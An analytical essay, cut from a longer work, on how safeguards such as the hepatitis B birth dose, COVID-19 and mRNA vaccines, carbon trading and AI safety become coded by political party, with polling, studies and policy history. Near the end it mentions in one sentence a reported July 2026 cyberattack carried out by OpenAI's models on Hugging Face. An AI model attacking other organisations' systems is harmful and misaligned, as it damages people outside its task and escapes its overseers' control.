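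Coverage among all newborns fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 77.9% in 2023, 75.4% in 2024, 69.0% in 2025 and 65.6% in the first half of 2026. About three quarters of the fall had happened by the end of 2025, nearly all of it before the vote. In *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling, With Nina Masters* (2026), Masters links the decline, which began in mid-2023, to vaccine hesitancy. The hesitancy followed years of dispute over COVID-19 vaccines, but the records do not include parents' politics, so they can't show whether it was partisan.

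Forecasts of the harm depend on what parents are expected to do. ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable* describes a model in which delaying the first dose to two months raises chronic infections by 19% over 20 years, and leaving it to individual decisions raises them by 83%. The second figure assumes that about half of all children would still lack protection at age 20, which is pessimistic because many babies who miss the birth dose get the vaccine later.

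On 16 March 2026 a federal judge set aside the panel's vote, ruling that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory committees. According to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026), the government did not appeal that part of the ruling. It is contesting only the block on 13 of Kennedy's appointees, and the panel had not met between the ruling and the appeal hearing on 6 October. The restored recommendation for all newborns was still in force on 3 December, according to *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). A lawfully appointed panel could vote to end it again. *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in August calling for fewer childhood vaccine recommendations.

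Quiet adoption kept the hepatitis B vaccine largely out of party politics for more than 30 years, but it also left the birth dose dependent on a committee, the ACIP, whose members one official could replace. A reversal could reach the states by the same administrative route as the original recommendation. Kahan and Landrum quote a Connecticut law they call typical, which based the state's vaccination standard on the schedules of the ACIP and two doctors' associations. The quoted passage had no rule for disagreements among the three.

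## COVID-19 vaccines and the mRNA platform

A Republican administration paid for much of the work behind America's COVID-19 vaccines. Operation Warp Speed, which President Trump launched in 2020, funded several kinds of vaccine, including the new mRNA type, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *US Gov't Winding Down Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025). An mRNA vaccine triggers an immune response by giving the body's cells instructions for making a fragment of a virus. Trump called these vaccines a "modern-day miracle", according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). Republicans were still much less likely than Democrats to take the vaccines, even though a Republican sponsor raised Republican support for a policy by 19 percentage points in the carbon-pricing experiment.

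### How the gap opened

COVID-19 was politically coded before any vaccine existed. By May 2020, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say they wore masks or kept their distance, according to KFF (2021), a non-profit that researches health policy. In September 2020, while Trump was still president, most Republicans told KFF they would not get vaccinated, while Democrats were more evenly split.

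While doses were scarce, vaccination rates differed little between counties that had voted for Joe Biden and those that had voted for Trump. In April 2021, about 23% of people in Biden counties and 21% in Trump counties were vaccinated (*Political gap in vaccine distribution continues to grow, study shows*). By 13 September, the figures were 52.8% and 39.9% (Kates, Tolbert and Orgera, 2021, *The Red/Blue Divide in COVID-19 Vaccination Rates*). Early on, both kinds of county had more willing people than doses, so reluctance had little effect until supply caught up.

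In KFF's surveys, the share of adults who were unvaccinated fell from 43% in April 2021 to 27% in October. Republicans and people who leaned Republican made up 42% of the unvaccinated in April and 60% in October, while Democrats and people who leaned Democratic went from 36% to 17%. The number of unvaccinated Democrats therefore fell by about 70%, and the number of unvaccinated Republicans by only about 10%. Party predicted vaccination better than age, race, education or health insurance did.

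The table tracks the gap in KFF's later polls. Its figures come from KFF, Advisory Board (2021), Fox News' *Vaccine messaging caused greater hesitancy*, and *Just 23% of U.S. Adults 'Definitely' Plan to Get New COVID Shot*.

| Survey answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had at least one dose, September 2021 | 90% | 58% | 32 |
| Planned to get the new vaccine, September 2023 | 70% | 24% | 46 |
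| Confident that the vaccine is safe, September 2023 | 84% | 36% | 48 |
| Confident that the vaccine is safe, January 2026 | 79% | 28% | 51 |

Most Republicans got a first dose, so ideological coding slowed the vaccine's adoption but did not confine it to one party. Republicans were more resistant to later doses. In a poll published in August 2025, 59% of Republicans said they would "definitely not" get a COVID-19 vaccine that autumn, according to KFF (2025).

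### Deaths among registered voters

In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) examined whether the gap led to deaths. They matched 538,159 deaths of people aged 25 or over in Ohio and Florida between 2018 and 2021 to voter records from 2017. Florida's records give each voter's registered party. For Ohio, the researchers used the party primary in which a person had recently voted. They left out independents. They used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many to expect in each county, party and age group without a pandemic. The excess death rate is the percentage by which actual deaths exceeded that estimate.

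| Period | Republicans | Democrats | Gap, adjusted for age and state (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 (95% interval −2.5 to 0.3) |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 (95% interval 6.0 to 9.3) |

In the second period, about 258 additional Republicans and 181 additional Democrats died for every 1,000 deaths expected in normal times. The gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost absent in those with the highest rates.

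The difference in vaccination was big enough to cause the difference in death rates. If a vaccine cuts the risk of death by 90%, and 90% of one group and 60% of another are vaccinated, the second group will die at about 2.4 times the rate of the first. The measured ratio was 1.4. A lower ratio is expected because most of those who died were old, and older people in both parties were more likely to be vaccinated.

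However, Wallace and colleagues had no data on individuals' vaccination status or cause of death, and their database covers only about five sixths of American deaths. Republicans may also have differed in health or insurance, or taken fewer other precautions. Those differences could explain the result only if they began to matter in spring 2021, which is possible because the more contagious Delta variant arrived at about that time. Two of the detailed results fit the vaccine explanation poorly. The gap came mainly from Ohio and was small and mostly not statistically significant in Florida, and among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since the working paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, had put the later gap at 10.4 points.

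County data, however, show a partisan gap in death rates even before vaccines. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties, according to *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*. County and individual data may differ partly because unchecked spread in a county endangers residents of both parties, whereas a vaccine mostly protects the person who takes it. A gap between individual Republicans and Democrats could then appear only once vaccines were available.

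### Endorsements by Trump and other politicians

Several teams tested whether Republican politicians could narrow the gap. Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, showed unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement by leading Republicans, one by leading Democrats, or none. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7% higher than those who saw none, and 7.0% higher than those who saw the Democratic endorsement.

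*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) tested a one-minute clip of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. The participants were 387 Trump voters who were not yet fully vaccinated. Among those who saw the clip, 24% said they would refuse the vaccine, compared with 35% of those who saw no clip. A clip of Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, listing five facts about the vaccine made almost no difference (34%). The sample was small, the participants were unusually well educated, and the effect of Trump's clip only just reached statistical significance.

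In *Endorsements vs. information* (2025), Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues asked 14,946 adults in October 2020 about a hypothetical vaccine. Telling them that Trump endorsed it lowered the share who said they would probably take it by 9 percentage points. The endorsement made Democrats less willing to take it and only strong Republicans more willing, so at that stage Democrats were judging the vaccine partly by who endorsed it. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

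Six months later the team repeated the test on 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated, and no endorser increased willingness to get vaccinated on average. Endorsements from Biden and Barack Obama lowered it by about 10 and 11 points, respectively, among Democrats as well as Republicans. People who were still unvaccinated by then may have cared little for either party, or taken any endorsement as a bad sign. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* describes another trial from the same month, which found only mixed evidence that conservatives responded especially well to Trump.

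These experiments all measured intentions, but Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, counted vaccinations. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed Trump praising the vaccine on Fox News, and ran them in randomly chosen counties. Their best estimate is 103 additional first doses in each of 1,014 counties, or about one per dollar. But their margin of error implies a 95% range from 52 fewer doses per county to 257 more, and the estimate weakened when they gave populous counties more weight. Among these Trump-leaning counties, the less strongly pro-Trump ones responded more, which is surprising if the advertisement worked through loyalty to him.

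Trump's endorsement probably increased uptake a little, mostly early on and among people who had not yet decided, but it could not undo the vaccines' ideological coding. In December 2021, part of an audience in Dallas booed him when he said he had received a booster.

### Party cues, mandates and distrust

Party cues are one explanation for the gap. The endorsements that worked moved Republicans by roughly 6 to 11 points, well short of the 32-point gap in first doses, but a one-minute clip has little influence compared with months of hostile commentary from politicians and television hosts. By autumn 2021, 88% of unvaccinated Republicans and 54% of vaccinated ones thought the news exaggerated the seriousness of the pandemic, while few vaccinated Democrats did. People who think a disease is a minor danger have little reason to want a vaccine against it, whoever paid to develop it. This may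 be why Trump's sponsorship mattered so little, since Republicans had taken a position on the disease before they took one on the vaccines.

A second explanation is that people resented being forced. In KFF's October 2021 survey, 96% of unvaccinated Republicans called vaccination a personal choice, but so did 73% of vaccinated Republicans, so many people held this view and got the vaccine anyway. Most of the gap had also opened before President Biden announced his broad vaccine requirements for employers on 9 September 2021. In another of Baxter-King and colleagues' experiments, telling unvaccinated people that a restaurant, match or trip required proof of vaccination slightly raised their willingness to get vaccinated in most cases, with no consistent difference between the parties. Real mandates may have caused more resentment, because facing the loss of a job is worse than imagining a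 missed evening out. Objections to mandates explain opposition to the laws well, but they do not explain many refusals of a free and voluntary dose in the summer of 2021.

The third explanation is distrust of health agencies, which had given people some reason for it. In spring 2021 officials suggested that vaccinated people would rarely spread the virus, but Delta then spread among them. The CDC told vaccinated people they could take off their masks indoors, then reversed itself within months. Robert Redfield, who ran the agency under Trump, has blamed official messaging for making people more hesitant. Yet Baxter-King and colleagues found that mentioning the CDC's recommendation still moved both parties toward its position by similar amounts. It raised support for the agency's mask policy by 6 points in June 2021 and by 1.5 points that September, after the reversal. The smaller effect may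 reflect lost trust, but the policy had also changed, and far more people already supported the new one.

More recent figures on trust in the CDC are hard to interpret because Republicans now run the agency. KFF (2026) found that 55% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans trusted the CDC for vaccine information in early 2026. Democrats' trust had dropped 9 points in a few months, as the administration shortened the list of vaccines recommended for children. Republicans did not become confident in the agency once their own party controlled it, which suggests that their distrust is more than a reaction to Democratic officials.

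Partisan cues from politicians and commentators fit the timing best, and distrust of the agencies probably made people more willing to accept them. The effects of cues and distrust are hard to separate because attacking the agencies was itself one of those cues.

### Influenza and childhood vaccines

Republicans are also warier than Democrats of other vaccines. In January 2026, 82% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were confident that flu vaccines are safe, according to KFF. For the hepatitis B vaccine, which had stayed out of party politics for decades, the figures were 85% and 61%. In 2023, 76% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans had received that season's flu vaccine or expected to.

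Some of the partisan gap in flu vaccination predates COVID-19. *Comorbidities, sociodemographic factors, and determinants of health on COVID-19 fatalities* cites research linking Republican affiliation with lower flu vaccination in earlier pandemics. Without comparable polls from before 2020, it is impossible to say how much the COVID-19 dispute widened the gap.

Support for the oldest childhood vaccines has declined least. KFF (2026) found that about nine in ten parents consider it important to vaccinate children against polio and against measles, mumps and rubella. ConsumerAffairs' *2025 Flu Shots and Vaccines* reports that about 16% of parents had delayed or skipped a recommended childhood vaccine other than those for flu and COVID-19, and that Republicans were among the groups more likely to have done so. That figure is consistent with broad support, but measles spreads so easily that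 even a small minority matters.

### From one vaccine to a technology

Opponents of the COVID-19 vaccines have also turned against mRNA, the technology behind the two most widely used ones. A bill introduced in Minnesota in 2025 would have classed mRNA products as weapons of mass destruction. But Montana's Republican-majority House voted down a ban on mRNA vaccines that year. State legislators considered more than 400 vaccine measures between August 2025 and July 2026, some of them about mRNA, according to *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Of these measures, 209 aimed to weaken vaccination rules or public trust in vaccines, and only nine became law.

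The federal government did more by administrative means. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop an mRNA vaccine against bird flu, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August it began winding down another 22 mRNA projects, worth nearly $500 million. It ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech and rejected proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi, but let a few nearly complete projects finish.

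Health Secretary Kennedy gave a scientific reason for the decision, saying that the data showed mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections" and that the money would go to safer and broader methods that keep working as viruses mutate. HHS named whole-virus vaccines as an example. *HHS Announces Wind-Down of mRNA Vaccine Development Activities* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2025) reports that scientists called the claim unsubstantiated because the vaccines protect against severe illness and death. Jerome Adams, surgeon general in Trump's first term, said that "this move is going to cost lives" (BioPharm International, 2025).

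Kennedy has a point about infection, because protection against catching COVID-19 fades within months and new variants weaken it further. But that is a poor reason to prefer whole-virus vaccines. Flu vaccines made from whole viruses also need updating as the virus changes, and manufacturers have to grow the virus first, whereas an mRNA vaccine needs only a new genetic sequence. That speed may be worth more than lasting protection in a pandemic. Cost doesn't convincingly explain the decision either, since the department planned to spend the money on other vaccines. The Washington Post reported months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists beforehand.

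HHS said the cancellation did not affect the department's other uses of mRNA, which left cancer research exempt. Moderna and Merck are developing an mRNA treatment that trains a patient's immune system to attack mutations in their own tumour. In a trial of 157 people with melanoma, adding it to an existing drug cut the risk of recurrence or death by about half over three years. The companies once called it a personalised cancer vaccine and now call it an "individualized neoantigen therapy". The new name is arguably more accurate, because the patients already have cancer, but it also avoids the word "vaccine". It would not protect the treatment from a state ban on all mRNA products. The exemption also does not make cancer research independent of the vaccine projects that lost their funding, because the two use many of the same manufacturing methods.

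### Separate recommendations by groups of states

For decades nearly every state took its vaccine advice from the CDC. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, acting as the West Coast Health Alliance, issued joint recommendations on vaccines against COVID-19, flu and respiratory syncytial virus. A group of northeastern states set up a similar body that month. Nearly all the members of both groups have Democratic governors. By July 2026 a dozen states had passed laws to protect childhood vaccine recommendations from federal changes, according to CIDRAP. Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma went in the opposite direction, passing laws that require reports on infant and child deaths to list recent vaccinations.

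A state can tell its doctors what to recommend, let pharmacists give a vaccine and make the insurers it regulates pay for it. It has less power over supply, because a federal programme that relies on federal recommendations buys the vaccines for about half of American children. CIDRAP's *CDC inaction delays COVID shots for low-income children* reports one result. The state alliances may also strengthen the ideological coding they were meant to work around, because a parent who compares their vaccine list with the federal one will see that one comes from Democratic governors and the other from a Republican administration.

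How much the split matters depends on the disease. Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so an outbreak shrinks only when more than about 93% of people are immune. In a state with 96% immunity, each case leads to 0.6 new cases on average and the outbreak dies out, while in a state with 84% immunity, each case leads to 2.4 and the outbreak grows. Travellers from the second state would keep bringing the virus into the first, where babies too young for the vaccine could catch it. COVID-19 vaccines do less than the measles vaccine to stop transmission, so a state that uses them widely is harmed less by low uptake in neighbouring states.

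So far, states differ more in their vaccine advice than in their school requirements. No state had ended its core childhood requirements by July 2026, though Arizona and New Hampshire came close. Florida's Republican administration had campaigned to abolish its own, but *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* (Sheridan, 2026) reports that by June the effort had failed for the time being. In his August order on childhood vaccines, President Trump also threatened to sue states that allow no religious exemption from school requirements. Only California, Connecticut, Maine and New York allow neither religious nor personal exemptions, according to Stateline's *Trump vaccine order takes aim at states that limit exemptions* (2026).

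## What separates the safeguards that were adopted from those that were blocked

Safeguards associated with one political side range from nearly full use to none, so the association alone does not determine whether a safeguard is adopted. The last column of the table lists public support, the law, and actual use, in that order.

| Safeguard | Associated with | Who paid | What users gained | Whose agreement it needed | Support; law; use |
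|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur trading, 1990 | A Republican president | Power companies and their customers | Money, for plants with cheap cuts | Congress | Broad; passed by both parties; nearly full compliance |
| Carbon trading, 2009 | Democrats | Fuel and electricity customers | Money, for plants with cheap cuts | Congress | Varied with the sponsor; died in the Senate; no national market |
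| US wind and solar farms | Both parties, later mainly Democrats | Customers and taxpayers | Money | Developers and permit offices | Falling among Republicans; credits cut in 2025; still growing |
| Nuclear power | Republicans more than Democrats | Customers and taxpayers | Money, but rarely from new plants | Governments and power companies | Rising in the US; US credits kept, German plants closed; few new US plants |
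| ALARA radiation rule | Regulators | Plant operators | Lower doses for workers | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No comparable polls; in force, but deletion proposed in 2026; routine at plants |
| Sterile seed | Monsanto | Farmers | Repeat sales, for seed companies only | Seed companies and governments | Farm groups opposed; illegal in India and Brazil; never sold |
| Golden Rice | Multinational companies, despite public ownership | Public bodies and donors | Possibly better nutrition | Regulators and judges, then farmers | Disputed; permit revoked in 2024; halted |
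| Gene-edited crops in the EU | Seed companies and farm groups | Plant breeders and growers | Possibly better harvests | EU governments and Parliament | Disputed; separate law applies from 2028; none yet |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | No party, until recently | Insurers and public programmes | Protection | Health boards, then parents | Little conflict for decades; required in most states; 90% of toddlers in 2000, but birth doses now falling |
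| HPV vaccine | Merck and its campaign for mandates | Insurers and public programmes | Protection | Legislatures for mandates, parents for doses | Divided by values; few mandates; 78% of teenagers by 2024 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Trump's government, later mainly Democrats | Taxpayers | Protection | Each adult | Split by party; approved, with disputed mandates; 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans by September 2021 |

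Five patterns fit these cases reasonably well, though all have exceptions. Each is worth stating only if some possible event would prove it wrong.

### 1. Individual choices give partial uptake, and votes give all or nothing

Ideological coding can do more harm to a safeguard that needs a legislative majority than to one that individuals each choose. Most Republicans took a COVID-19 vaccine, whereas only 4% of House Republicans voted for carbon trading. A vaccine still protects the people who take it even if four in ten refuse, but a bill that falls short of a majority has no effect. The advantage of needing only a few people's agreement is that the safeguard can reach everyone if they agree.

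Where individuals choose whether to adopt a safeguard, the partisan gap can last for years. *Political Ideology and U.S. Electric Vehicle Adoption* (Davis, Li and Springel, 2026) covers new vehicle registrations between 2012 and 2023. The most Democratic tenth of counties accounted for about half of the electric vehicles but only 30% of all vehicles, so a new vehicle there was about 2.3 times as likely to be electric as one elsewhere. Each additional percentage point of Democratic vote was associated with an electric share 0.033 percentage points higher, or 0.026 after adjusting for income, population density, petrol prices and differences between states. In a separate survey, Democrats and Republicans were equally good at recognising electric models from pictures, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the gap. Davis and colleagues don't claim that ideology caused the purchases, and Democratic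 counties may differ in other ways, such as in their number of public chargers.

If this regularity holds, a strongly coded safeguard that people choose individually should not be equally common on both sides when both can equally afford it. Yet rooftop solar is almost equally common on both sides. In a national study reported by Electrek, registered Democrats made up 34% of people in homes with panels and 31% in comparable homes without them, while Republicans made up 20% and 22%. So a Democrat was only about 1.2 times as likely as a Republican to live in a home with panels.

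### 2. Safeguards that pay their users spread in hostile territory

Comparing homeowners within one state is a good way to test how politics affects solar adoption, because they get similar amounts of sunshine. PsyPost's *Republicans slower to adopt solar panels* describes a study by Fedor Dokshin and Mircea Gherghina, who linked 62,972 solar installations in New York to property and voter records. Democratic homeowners were about 1.45 times as likely as Republicans to install panels. However, Republicans responded more strongly when electricity prices rose, and they were more likely to lease panels, which requires little money upfront. The partisan gap shrank as solar became better value.

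The wind developers waiting for the Pentagon are one exception. Electric cars are another, and they are harder to explain because buying a car needs no permit. Although the market grew enormously between 2012 and 2023, the most Democratic tenth of counties still accounted for 45% of electric vehicles in 2023. Part of the reason may be that manufacturers offered few electric models that rural buyers wanted. The most Democratic counties accounted for only about a third of electric trucks and vans, but these made up just 3% of the electric market.

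This pattern would not hold if a safeguard became clearly cheaper to own and needed no special permission, yet only one political side adopted it. Electric cars are not a clear test, because whether they save money depends on the model, the mileage and the price of petrol.

### 3. A new name helps when something else changes too

The EU's law on gene-edited crops avoided the word "modified", but the techniques had also changed. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis committed billions of dollars to wetlands and flood protection while blocking policies to reduce emissions and avoiding the subject of climate change. The policies he funded differed from those he blocked in more than wording, because a flood barrier protects the people who pay for it.

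Results were poor when little changed except the name or the owner. Calling nuclear power "atomic" did not improve opinions of it, and campaigners treated a publicly funded project on reversible seed sterility as the return of Terminator. The best counterevidence would be a bill that failed under one name and passed under another, with the same terms, the same people paying and the same legislators voting. None of the cases in the table includes such a bill, so they cannot show that relabelling works on its own.

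### 4. Coding attaches to remedies more readily than to a whole field

The 2025 repeal spared nuclear power and carbon capture, and the health department exempted cancer research when it cancelled mRNA vaccine projects.

The repeal of the endangerment finding is the hardest case to reconcile with this. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that six greenhouse gases threatened human health, which obliged it to regulate them. President Trump revoked the finding on 12 February 2026 (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?*). This removed the basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars, power plants and factories, regardless of the technology that companies might have used to meet them.

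Nuclear plants produce electricity and captured carbon dioxide can be used to extract oil, so someone who doubts climate change can still want both technologies. A limit on greenhouse gases has little purpose apart from reducing the disputed risk. A party that denies a risk will therefore probably support only those remedies that have another use. This claim would be wrong if such a party dropped all of those remedies too.

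### 5. The next government often reverses what one party enacts

*Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* (Heninger, 2024) describes how US climate diplomacy reversed when the presidency changed parties. Clinton negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, and George W. Bush refused to implement it. Obama joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, Trump left it, and Biden rejoined. Domestic laws are harder to undo, but partisan factors affected their chance of repeal more than anything else the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead measured (LSE, 2015). Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed. The 2022 climate law consisted largely of tax credits that one party had passed alone, so it would have been vulnerable even if nobody had disputed climate change.

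President Obama's health care law is the best-known exception to the pattern that laws passed with votes from both parties last longer. It passed without Republican votes in 2010, and the campaign to repeal it failed in 2017. Broad initial acceptance also did not guarantee survival for the hepatitis B birth dose or the sulphur market. A fair test would follow every law of a given kind over several changes of government. The pattern would be false if one-party laws lasted as long as those with votes from both parties.

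### Selection, cost and the American evidence

The cases are in this comparison because they were controversial or contrasted well with a controversial case. A safeguard that became ideologically coded but spread without incident would have attracted less research, so the table probably overstates how much ideological coding hinders adoption. The five regularities also come from the same eleven cases that support them, so some of the fit could be chance. Better evidence would come from a set of cases selected regardless of controversy, such as every rule a health agency proposed in a given year.

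Cost is difficult to separate from coding, even in principle. The earlier estimate was that cost explained about a third of the fall in Republican votes for emissions trading, which assumed that a higher price put off both parties equally. But The Loop's *Left and right's climate support affected differently by cost increase* reports that right-leaning voters support climate policies less and also react more strongly to rising costs. If legislators are similar, cost explains more than a third. But people who doubt a risk have good reason to pay less to reduce it, so coding may cause some of right-leaning voters' stronger reaction to cost. When two causes multiply each other's effects, there is no correct way to divide the result between them.

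Evidence from other countries suggests that party matters less to the passage of climate laws than in the United States. Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2015), in *The political economy of passing climate change legislation*, examined nearly 500 climate laws from 1990 to 2013 and found no significant difference between the number passed by left-wing and right-wing governments. The possible exception was a group of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), where right-wing governments passed fewer. Even in that group, Britain's main climate law passed in 2008 with almost unanimous support.

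Counting laws can miss much of the effect of ideological coding. The database counts weak and strong laws equally, does not record enforcement, and keeps only the latest version of an amended law. Two parties could pass the same number of laws even if one party's laws were far more demanding.

*The Long Shadow of Partisan Hostility* (Grant, Jorgenson and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,115 fossil-fuelled power plants in 92 democracies and found that plants emitted more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity where supporters of rival parties disliked each other more. According to CU Boulder's *Political polarization can spur CO2 emissions, stymie climate action*, emission rates were 11% below average in Uruguay, the least hostile country, and nearly 8% above average in Poland, the most hostile. The researchers adjusted for other influences, but Poland's dependence on coal is much older than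 its present parties. General partisan hostility is also different from the ideological coding of a particular risk. Britain, for example, has rancorous politics but closed its last coal plant in 2024.

### Did partisanship change emissions much?

Emissions from American power plants support the view that partisan conflict has affected the climate less than people commonly assume. In 2015 the Obama administration issued the Clean Power Plan, a rule meant to cut power plants' carbon dioxide emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended it before it took effect. Emissions still fell to 31% below the 2005 level by 2019 and 38% below it in 2020, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Power Plant CO2 Pollution Fell 38 Percent From 2005 to 2020*. The pandemic explains part of the 2020 drop, but ACOEL (2025), an association of environmental lawyers, notes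 that emissions in 2022 were also well below the forecast for 2030 under the rule. EPA (2017) had already concluded that much of the planned reduction would happen without the rule.

R Street makes a broader version of the argument, finding that America's carbon emissions per dollar of economic output fell at a similar rate during three recent presidential terms despite very different climate policies. Some forecasts also depend heavily on economic conditions. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026* (2026) projects that, under the policies in place in June 2026, national emissions in 2040 will be 27% to 41% below their 2005 level, depending on fuel prices, technology costs and economic growth.

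However, policy may still have helped reduce power plants' emissions. Cheap gas, wind and solar power caused much of the decline, but the Environmental Integrity Project also credits rules on mercury, wastewater and coal ash that raised the cost of burning coal. Some of those rules took effect under President Trump, which is one reason a comparison of presidential terms can mislead. Their legal basis was also partly bipartisan, since the Senate had passed the Clean Air Act unanimously in 1970. The Clean Power Plan's target turned out to be easy to meet, so blocking the rule made little difference to emissions, but a stricter rule might have cut them further.

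Bermel's model suggests that party conflict matters more for pollution rules than for tax credits. It compares current policy with a continuation of both the 2022 tax credits and President Biden's pollution rules. On average, current policy preserves 67% of the emission cuts between 2025 and 2035, but the gap widens over the decade, and by 2035 power plants emit 119% more than under the earlier policies. Bermel attributes the loss of the deepest cuts to the repeal of the pollution rules, not the tax credits. The rules would have closed nearly all coal plants by 2035. Companies have a market incentive to build cheap solar farms, but less reason to close old coal plants that still make money. Bermel assumes that the rules would have survived in court, so the true loss may be smaller.

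### What a committed party can win

Partisanship can also help to enact a safeguard. The political scientists Megan Mullin and Patrick Egan argue that greater unity among Democrats has created a way to pass climate policy (article summarised in UCLA Luskin Center for Innovation, 2023). Carbon trading had divided the party in 2009. In 2022 the party held half the seats in the Senate and passed its climate law with every Democratic vote, through a budget procedure that the minority could not filibuster. The law needed no Republican votes, but negotiators had to satisfy Joe Manchin, a Democrat from coal-dependent West Virginia.

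Majority parties in Congress rarely achieve their policy priorities without support from the minority party. Frances Lee and James Curry examined 254 of these priorities over 30 years and found that the parties achieved only 10, or 4%, without such support, according to the University of Maryland. Most successful laws had support from both sides. Consensus is not necessarily the better strategy for every safeguard, though, because a party may act alone precisely when the other side offers nothing it wants.

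Suppose one party could pass a law that cut emissions by 100 million tons a year, while a compromise would cut 40 million. If the first law lasted three years and the second lasted ten, the compromise would cut emissions more in total, by 400 million tons against 300 million. The comparison changes if the first law pays for equipment that keeps working after repeal. A wind farm built with a tax credit keeps producing electricity after Congress abolishes the credit, whereas repealing a pollution limit lets a company keep running a coal plant it had planned to close.

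## How AI safety came to be associated with particular groups

AI safety is the effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, above all by escaping human control. It entered national politics much later than climate change or vaccines, and most Americans in both parties want stricter regulation of AI. Yet on 14 September 2026 President Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a "hoax" and suggested that the people warning about it had also warned about climate change. By then, people associated AI safety with a philosophical movement, a Democratic president and one company.

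### Effective altruists and rationalists

Many of the first people to work on AI safety full-time belonged to two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. Rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to teach clearer reasoning, partly so that more people would take the danger from AI seriously. Effective altruists try to find the uses of money and time that do the most good. Some concluded that reducing the risk of human extinction should come first, because it would protect every later generation as well as this one.

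Neither community set out to serve a party. Rationalists have long included many libertarians, while about three quarters of the effective altruists who answer the movement's surveys place themselves left of centre. Donations strengthened the link with Democrats. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and probably the largest private donor to AI safety work, also gives heavily to Democratic campaigns. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, gave openly to Democrats and, by his own account, secretly to Republicans. His exchange collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Both men invested early in Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose.

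### The quarrel with AI ethics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers in AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as biased hiring software. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) collected complaints from both camps in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They think the two camps overlap far more than the quarrel suggests.

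Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophe without evidence and rarely explain how AI would cause it. They see extinction as a natural worry for affluent people who are seldom affected by present harms, and say that focusing on it draws money and regulators' attention away from people AI is already hurting. Some trace the whole field to a cluster of ideologies with roots in eugenics, which they call TESCREAL, an acronym that includes effective altruism and longtermism (concern for distant generations). Safety researchers answer that these critics use labels such as "fearmongering" instead of arguments, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

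Much of the disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is about how likely AI is to escape control. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build systems they can't control, while ethics researchers consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Each group's priorities follow fairly naturally from its view. Recent events have made loss of control easier to imagine, though they fall far short of extinction. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) mentions a cyberattack that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, another AI company.

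Progressives also have a reason to be suspicious of warnings about AI catastrophe, however likely the catastrophe is. A company that says its product might destroy humanity is also advertising the product's power, and large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But the left is not united, and Senator Bernie Sanders has spoken of AI as a possible threat to human existence. Bristow and colleagues point out that both camps want binding regulation and support many of the same policies.

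### Biden's order and the order against "woke AI"

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed concerns of both camps. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and it required federal agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the order as one result of an "inside game", in which safety advocates took jobs in government, think tanks and AI companies instead of campaigning in public.

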